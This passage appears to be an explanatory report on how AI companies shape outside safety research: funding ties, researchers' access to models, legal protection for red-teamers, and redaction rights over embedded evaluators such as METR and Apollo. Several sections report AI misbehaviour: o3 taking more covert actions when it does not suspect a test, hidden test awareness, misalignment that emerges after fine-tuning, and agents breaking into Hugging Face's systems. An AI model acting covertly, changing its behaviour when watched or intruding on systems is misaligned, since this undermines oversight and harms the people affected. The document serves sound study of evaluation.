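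The clause has an innocent explanation, since donors often back a particular person and don't want their money to pass to someone they know nothing about. A right to stop paying if Lütge left would have been enough to address that concern. A right to approve his successor goes further, because the university would have had to consider which candidates Facebook would accept. That right would also have given Facebook influence over the institute's direction without a veto over individual studies, so Lütge could have been right that he was free to choose his research.

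The institute's first six projects, worth about €2.3 million in total, provide some evidence for each side of the argument. One was to model how hate speech and fake news spread and to study what was responsible, including the likely role of the platforms' own algorithms. Facebook is unlikely to have wanted an unfavourable finding on that question. Another was to test whether automated messages could persuade people who spread fake news to reconsider. This resembles the distracting research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise, because it concerns users' behaviour rather than the product's design.

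The other four dealt with self-driving cars, medical advice, factory work and the regulation of AI software. None of the six was mainly about targeted advertising, the business Powles had in mind. This may simply reflect the Munich professors' interests, since an engineering university has good reasons to study cars and factories.

The institute (IEAI) later awarded over €1.3 million to seven more projects, on subjects including education, law and mining. It has also found other supporters, as Lütge said it would, so it no longer depends on Meta alone. It now lists companies, research agencies, the university and the Bavarian government as sources of support, and includes Meta among its "past and current" partners.

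The university also kept its connection with the company. In December 2023, the university joined the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open-source AI, according to Schmitz (2023) in *Trustworthy AI*.

Most of the critics wrote before the institute had published anything, so they couldn't point to a distorted finding, and the public record of the dispute doesn't contain one. It is easier to show that the university made a mistake by asking people to trust assurances about a document they couldn't read. The one clause that became public made those assurances look incomplete.

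### How universities protect researchers, and where the protections fail

Publishing the contract would have prevented much of the trouble in Munich. Osgyan could have read the clause about the director herself, and the university might have refused to sign it if it had expected her to read it. Universities can redact trade secrets or details of a security test and still disclose the terms on money, staffing and publication.

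A published contract doesn't show informal expectations. Facebook's offer to comment on proposals could have mattered whether or not it was in the agreement. Gifts are especially difficult because the paperwork may be just a short letter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's public list of award and fellowship winners, but the list leaves out direct grants the company made informally. A university could fill this gap with a register of all company money, including gifts, that names each recipient and the purpose.

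Many universities refuse to let a sponsor veto a paper. This is probably the most valuable rule, because it gives researchers something definite to cite when a company objects. A company can still delay a paper by using the full review period, or decline to pay for the next project. The rule also doesn't stop a donor from having a say over the director, as the Munich clause shows.

A donor's displeasure can affect researchers even when the donor has no contractual power over their work. In 2017 a Washington think tank that received money from Google parted with a team of researchers after a senior member wrote a post praising a European fine against the company. Williams reports an allegation that the post had angered Eric Schmidt. The think tank denied that Google was behind the decision. Even if that was true, other researchers funded by Google had seen critics of the company lose their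 place at the think tank, and a promise never to block a publication would not have reassured them much.

Funding for several years gives researchers time to publish findings the company dislikes before they have to ask for more money. It works best if the company pays everything at the start or can't stop the instalments. Otherwise the company may be able to decide each year whether to continue a five-year award. A student who joins in the fourth year is also less protected than one who joined in the first, because much less guaranteed funding remains. A university could reduce this problem by setting aside enough of its own money to let every student finish if the company stops funding the work.

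Review committees can act before any money arrives, when a university has the most power to change the terms. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford board that uses this stage for another purpose, to examine the possible harm to society from proposed AI research. Researchers can't receive grants from a large AI funding programme at the university until they have completed the board's review.

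A university could use the Stanford board's procedure to examine the influence of funders, although the board wasn't set up for that purpose. A committee could ask who suggested the topic, whether the company will see drafts, and how the laboratory would pay its staff if the company stopped funding it. The committee could hold back the money until the answers were satisfactory.

Such a committee would have its own conflicts of interest. The university that appoints it usually wants the grant, and many of the professors qualified to serve may have taken money from the same companies. Including members from other fields or universities might help, though they would know less about AI and might miss problems an insider would notice. The committee would also need the power to refuse a grant. The advisory board that the Bavarian ministry cited could suggest research topics to the Munich institute,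 but it couldn't remove a clause from a contract the university had already signed.

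## Access to models, computing power and data

A university laboratory that loses a company's grant can ask a charity, a government or a rival company for money. But if OpenAI closes the laboratory's account, nobody else can supply OpenAI's models without OpenAI's permission. Access can also end more suddenly than funding. A grant usually runs until a date set in a contract, and the staff keep their salaries until then, whereas a company can suspend an account halfway through an experiment.

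A company can also cut off research without meaning to. In May 2026 OpenAI began closing its self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access first, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start new training.

OpenAI also retires models, normally with at least six months' notice for those in general use. It set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Most customers can switch to a newer model, but a researcher repeating a published experiment needs the old one and would have to ask OpenAI's sales team about paying for dedicated capacity. Anthropic takes requests for some of its retired models at its standard prices. Both of OpenAI's changes applied to customers in general, and neither looks like a reaction to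 anyone's findings.

### What each level of access can show

The table lists kinds of access roughly from shallowest to deepest. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own software send questions to a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the internal signals it produces while answering.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A safety question it can help answer |
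|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Type questions and read the answers | Can an ordinary user get dangerous advice? |
| API | Send thousands of questions automatically | How often does the model fail, and in which languages or situations? |
| Full written reasoning | Read the model's chain of thought, and sometimes edit it | Did the model break a rule deliberately? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Can someone train the safeguards away? |
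| Weights and activations | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Does the model register something that it doesn't write down? |
| Training records | Examine the data and methods that produced the model | Where did a behaviour come from? |

A company can grant some kinds of access without the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data, source code and internal documents as a separate kind of access, because a company could show them to an auditor without giving access to the weights.

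Many useful studies need only the first two levels. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Swahili can ask it a few thousand questions in Swahili. Other findings require deeper access. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI later studied why this happens, according to polepole's forum post *Understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*. Betley and colleagues could not have discovered the effect by chatting with the released model, and they used the kind of fine-tuning service that OpenAI is now closing. They also found the effect in models whose weights anyone can download, so others can continue the work on those models.

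Deeper access matters most when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that the evaluation firm ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted its covert actions, such as withholding information from the user. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An outsider who could see only the model's answers could not have known how much of its behaviour was due to the test.

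A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of suspicion at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for written ones. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it would benefit from that rule. But the companies helped produce both sets of figures, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

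Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal something about its size and design. A malicious tester could also use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. The paper mainly proposes letting researchers work through a controlled interface, so that the weights stay on the company's servers.

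Running tests on a company's servers protects the company better than the researcher. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers have secrets of their own. The company might see their unpublished questions, and a later model trained on those questions would score well without being any safer.

Time limits what testers can do even with deep access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough for testers to run their existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones for an unfamiliar model, or to find out why a test failed and run it again.

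Training records are the hardest to obtain. Researchers could use them to help determine whether a model learned to deceive from particular documents or because its training rewarded deception. Apollo Research has proposed that an outside reviewer read the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. It argues that reviewers should cover several developers, because few people have the skills to recognise scheming. The public would have to trust the reviewer, since nobody else could check the conclusion.

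Companies also hold the records of people's conversations with their chatbots. A tester can show that a chatbot is capable of encouraging someone's delusions, but only the company can count how often it does. WildChat, a dataset released in 2024, is a partial substitute for these records. It contains about a million conversations from people who received free use of a chatbot in return for sharing their logs. These people knew that researchers might read what they wrote, so they probably left out the conversations that matter most for measuring how often chatbots encourage delusions.

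### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer researchers

Anthropic has given selected researchers access to its models since 2022, before Claude was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. All three companies now run application schemes, but these mostly make ordinary access cheaper rather than offer deeper access.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
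| Who can apply | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | People working on AI safety and alignment | Academic staff and doctoral students |
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, rarely more | No stated amount, plus higher usage limits |
| Selection | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Models | Publicly available | Standard models only | Gemini models |

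A thousand dollars is plenty for testing a model on short questions but too little for testing agents. If each run of a long task cost $5, it would pay for only 200 runs, or 10 tasks run 20 times each on a single model.

The company chooses the topics as well as the people. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) limits the credits to safety topics the company considers high priority. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and gives no reasons when it rejects one. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its own research priorities, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, but its list of interests is broad and includes how people could misuse its models. It particularly wants to support early-career researchers with little money, who are also the least able to replace the credits if OpenAI turns down their next application.

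Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* states that Google will grant and remove access "at Google's discretion". An older copy of the page advertised fine-tuning and a tool for viewing the model's word probabilities, but the June 2026 copy, Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), mentions neither. Google may only have edited the page, so the omission is weak evidence that it has withdrawn either one.

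The schemes put few formal limits on publication. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its models, including their weaknesses, and doesn't ask to approve papers. It asks researchers to report safety problems to it immediately. When a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users", which could mean fixing the flaw or closing the account of the person who found it. The Anthropic and Google pages set no separate publication rules.

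None of the three schemes exempts researchers from Anthropic's ordinary rules. Researchers who need to break those rules to test a model have two other routes. Anthropic runs a bounty programme for people who find ways around its safeguards, and researchers already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask the company to approve an exemption. Requiring that relationship makes some sense for security, because the employee can vouch for the researcher, but it also means that a critic with no contacts at Anthropic has a harder time testing its safeguards than a collaborator does.

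OpenAI gives far more support to scientists who use its products than to those who study them. In July 2026 it announced free access to advanced ChatGPT features for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000, as part of a $250 million initiative (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). The fields listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* include computer science, so some safety researchers can apply, but a sociologist studying how chatbots affect their users would need another source of access because the social sciences are not listed.

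### How ordinary testing can break the rules

CAISI's agreements let its staff attack a model's safeguards, but most outside researchers have no such permission. An attack might consist of 500 differently worded requests for help with crimes, and the account sending them looks much like a criminal's to the company's monitoring software. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic takes action when an account's rate of violations passes a threshold.

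*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company, suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case it describes, an artist who showed that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images lost his account several times without warning. The lost subscriptions cost him hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney blocked email addresses and credit cards, which made it hard to open another account.

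Lawsuits are a more remote risk. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who uses a computer system without authorisation, and copyright law has a similar rule on bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues' examples of action against researchers come from computer security. In the closest AI example, OpenAI responded to a copyright lawsuit from the New York Times by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its products to gather evidence.

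The paper also found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. But researchers can't know in advance whether the company will enforce them, so some may choose a safer subject. Longpre and colleagues heard of people testing milder attacks because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone who was deterred entirely.

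### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments, one of which was a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and respect privacy, and they would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, which mattered because Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves.

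A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. The paper proposed two ways to provide one. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get access, with each institution answerable for misuse by the people it approved. Or the company could continue to decide who gets access but restore wrongly suspended accounts through an appeals process open to outside scrutiny.

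One objection to the proposal is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well, since a court could judge people by what they did, and a criminal would fail that test. Account protection is harder, because a company has to decide within hours whether to block someone asking about nerve agents. Advance approval by a university would help, but a university held responsible for any misuse might approve only cautious projects. The company could also pick only friendly universities as partners, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

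Companies have adopted parts of the legal proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Companies have done less to protect researchers' accounts. OpenAI tells researchers who believe it suspended them in error to appeal through its help centre, so the company reviews its own decision. Anthropic permits testers to attack its safeguards through a bounty programme that it runs itself.

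In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which made three proposals for handling flaws that researchers find. The first was a standard form for reporting flaws, so that companies could reproduce and rank them more easily. The second was that every major developer should run a disclosure programme covering more than security bugs, with legal protection for those who use it. The third was a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

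HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other businesses, has since drafted standard wording for this legal protection. Companies can use its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, to authorise AI testing (HackerOne (2026)). CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. The wording protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop those companies from closing researchers' accounts.

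### Open models and public computers

Researchers can avoid suspension by working on open-weight models. They can fine-tune a downloaded model, read its activations and keep the same copy for years, and no company can switch it off. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the testing done outside companies used Meta's Llama models for this reason. But downloading a model did not remove every legal risk, because the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

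Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, a gap small enough for many purposes. A method for detecting deception that works on a strong open model has a fair chance of working on a closed one, though researchers still have to check that it does. But the delay is too long for a researcher who wants to warn people about something only the newest model can do.

Running large open models also takes expensive chips, which public computers can provide. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running nonstop, they would supply nearly 48 million chip-hours a year. A safety team that used 64 chips for a month would need about 46,000 chip-hours, or about 0.1 per cent of that. Many safety experiments would therefore fit easily if the people who allocate the time gave them priority over work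 on drugs, materials and climate. When AISI was founded, the government promised it priority on the network of public computers that includes Isambard-AI. University researchers have no such promise and must apply for time in competition with other fields.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines time on existing government-funded supercomputers with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. Its first call for projects favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, and by 2025 the programme had supported more than 400 research teams across many subjects.

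NAIRR's supercomputer time reduces researchers' dependence on AI companies. Its credits for models from OpenAI and other developers do so less, because those models still run on the developers' systems. NAIRR could still be useful as an intermediary. Longpre and colleagues suggested that it help choose the institutions that approve researchers for protected accounts, which would take that choice away from the companies.

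Even with more computing power, outside researchers need a company's cooperation to study a closed model's weights, the filters around it or its users' conversations. A team at Bristol could use an open model to build a tool that detects when the model suspects it is being tested, but Anthropic would decide whether anyone outside the company could try the tool on Claude's activations.

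## Publication rights of evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators embedded in an AI company see much more than researchers with ordinary API accounts, including unreleased models and internal records. Researchers with API accounts can publish any answer the model gives, but embedded evaluators have to agree in advance how much of what they see can be made public. University contracts usually let a sponsor delay a paper for a few months, whereas an AI company can often permanently remove evidence from an embedded evaluator's report.

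A publication clause specifies whether the company must approve the report before publication and what kinds of information it may redact. A company that gives up approval but can redact anything confidential still has considerable control over the report, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. Evaluators therefore also want the right to tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it mattered.

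METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It describes the terms of its work with AI companies in unusual detail. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had only informal arrangements with companies and no firm commitments on access. Some later agreements required it to submit certain reports to the company for approval. By October 2026, six of its staff had desks at Anthropic.

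### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

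METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at the time of the announcement. Its six staff have company laptops and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may describe the redaction and dispute it publicly without revealing the redacted information.

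Press accounts differ on the limits of this access. NDTV reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic could redact much the same categories. Both accounts may be true, but the two restrictions have different effects. Evaluators can tell readers that a redacted fact influenced their conclusion, even if they can't say what it was, but they may not know that a fact they were never shown exists.

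The first tier offers little protection, because Anthropic can decline to approve a report. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is partly reasonable, since a newcomer might misread a test or publish a dangerous detail by mistake. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

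Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. Because Anthropic will decide this after reading SecureBio's assessment of the company, SecureBio has an incentive to soften its criticism. Anthropic could reduce that incentive by letting someone else decide when an evaluator should get more access and better publication rights.

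Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority. Bank inspectors work for a public body and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It agreed on tasks and access separately with each assessor rather than setting up tiers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

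A six-person team from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

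Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the records or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

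The rule guards against gossip and honest misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI control over evidence that nobody wrote down, such as an account of managers ignoring a warning.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and with the access the two sides have agreed on. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

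OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they don't meet that pledge, because OpenAI gives each assessor only the access it considers necessary for the task. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in late September. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluators should carry it out, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with terms much weaker than Altman's pledge.

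| Arrangement | Access | Approval before publication | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Narrow investigation | Required | Anything, by withholding approval | Not stated |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Not required | Not stated in detail | Can challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier | Close to an employee's | Not required | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Can describe and challenge redactions |
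| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, records and staff | Only OpenAI's attestation for some staff accounts | Confidential information, including evidence | Can explain the effect of redactions |

### The conditions evaluators want

Evaluators had published their own minimum terms before either company announced its agreements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September. It had more than 200 signatories by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They set five conditions:

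- Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. An AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
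- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

METR's third-tier agreement comes closest on access and editorial control. But neither company's reported terms include a deadline for redactions or a promise not to retaliate.

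The signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. They know from experience where these arrangements fail, but they also stand to benefit from terms that strengthen evaluators. Their conditions are not especially extreme, though, since the exception for intellectual property alone could cover much of what a company would want to remove.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing, in the relevant assessment, any that remain. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

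METR restricts its own staff as well. Under the confidentiality rules it described in February 2026, staff may use only public information when commenting on AI companies. They refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which company is involved. They also learn not to reveal that METR lacks access to a model, because outsiders could then infer which models it can access.

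These rules help METR keep companies' trust, since it could lose access over one careless remark. They also mean that an employee who discovers something alarming can make it public only through METR's official work, where the company's redaction rights apply.

### The October negotiations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic announced its tiers a week later.

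Anthropic replied that Reuters hadn't accurately described all of the company's discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

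Neither reply fully contradicts Reuters. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI could control parts of a report without approving all of it. Reuters also saw a contract that let a company bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it has close to a veto over what evidence the firm can publish.

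The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That would protect secrets, but it would defeat the purpose of the private interviews METR wants, because few engineers would criticise their managers to an evaluator in front of a colleague.

Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR signed with OpenAI a month after Anthropic announced its employee-level access, so a ban on whole organisations evidently wasn't adopted. A ban on individuals would be easier to justify and would still let METR compare companies if it had enough staff for separate teams.

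Companies have some reason to fear leaks from evaluators. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. But a company's secrets are only as safe as the least secure organisation that holds them, and information kept on six company laptops on Anthropic's premises is probably safer than copies on an evaluator's servers.

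### What Anthropic removed from the November report

Anthropic used a broad redaction right on a METR report soon after announcing the narrower one. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because AI that improves AI could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

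METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes a German version of the redaction statement at the start of METR's report. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reported.

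METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Other researchers would especially want to check that analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

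Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the exact causes of the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

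Readers could still examine part of the argument. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists several published details. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR named three unreleased models by codename and gave approximate training dates. It also published the results of informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

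METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so readers could see roughly how much difference the secret data made. Readers had much less information for judging METR's claim that AI had caused the acceleration.

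METR was able to criticise Anthropic despite the company's redactions. On the same day, METR published a review comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

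According to McCandlish, the acceleration study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so the redactions do not breach METR's third-tier terms. Those terms would probably make it harder for Anthropic to remove an analysis of bottlenecks, unless the permitted categories are wider than press accounts suggest. But Anthropic had announced the new terms three weeks before METR published, and could have chosen to apply them.

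Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may well have liked the news that its progress had doubled, while rivals would have benefited from knowing how. The redactions are consistent with wanting both to protect the business and to avoid speeding up an AI race, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. The public version of METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato listed these omissions in a forum comment and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. The difference is probably due to access, because the more evidence an evaluator gets from inside a company, the more the company has the right to redact.

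### Goodwill and the silent exit

METR's most candid account of pressure on an evaluator is about its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but couldn't make such an operation highly robust.

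Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of nonpublic information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after those decisions, and the companies had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

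Any company could also withdraw before approving the release of its information, even after showing METR its models and reading the private report, and METR would not tell the public that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies took part other than the four that stayed. If companies with bad results were the most likely to leave, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

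METR could have named every participant at the start so that no company could withdraw unnoticed. But some companies might then have refused to join, and METR was trying to establish a kind of assessment that no law required. Allowing unannounced withdrawals may have been reasonable in a pilot, but it would be much harder to defend in a regular system of oversight.

METR acknowledged that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" had affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies.

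A careful author might drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone, but METR may have examined such claims more sceptically when they were unflattering, and readers can't check the claims it left out. The decision to avoid comparisons had a clearer drawback, because a government or customer choosing between companies would want to know which was safer.

A similar concern applies to METR and Redwood Research's report on an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The researchers planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed nonpublic information, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They said they had removed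 nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR and Redwood also said they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Their worry was partly about the public interest, since the public could end up knowing less if a harsh report ended all such investigations. But an evaluator can use this argument to soften almost any finding, even if the company makes no threat.

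METR has also criticised companies sharply. In an 8 May review, it wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to how Anthropic interpreted a staff survey, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. This is good evidence that an unfavourable review need not end a relationship, though by then Amodei had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and excluding a well-known critic would have been embarrassing.

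### Who pays the evaluators

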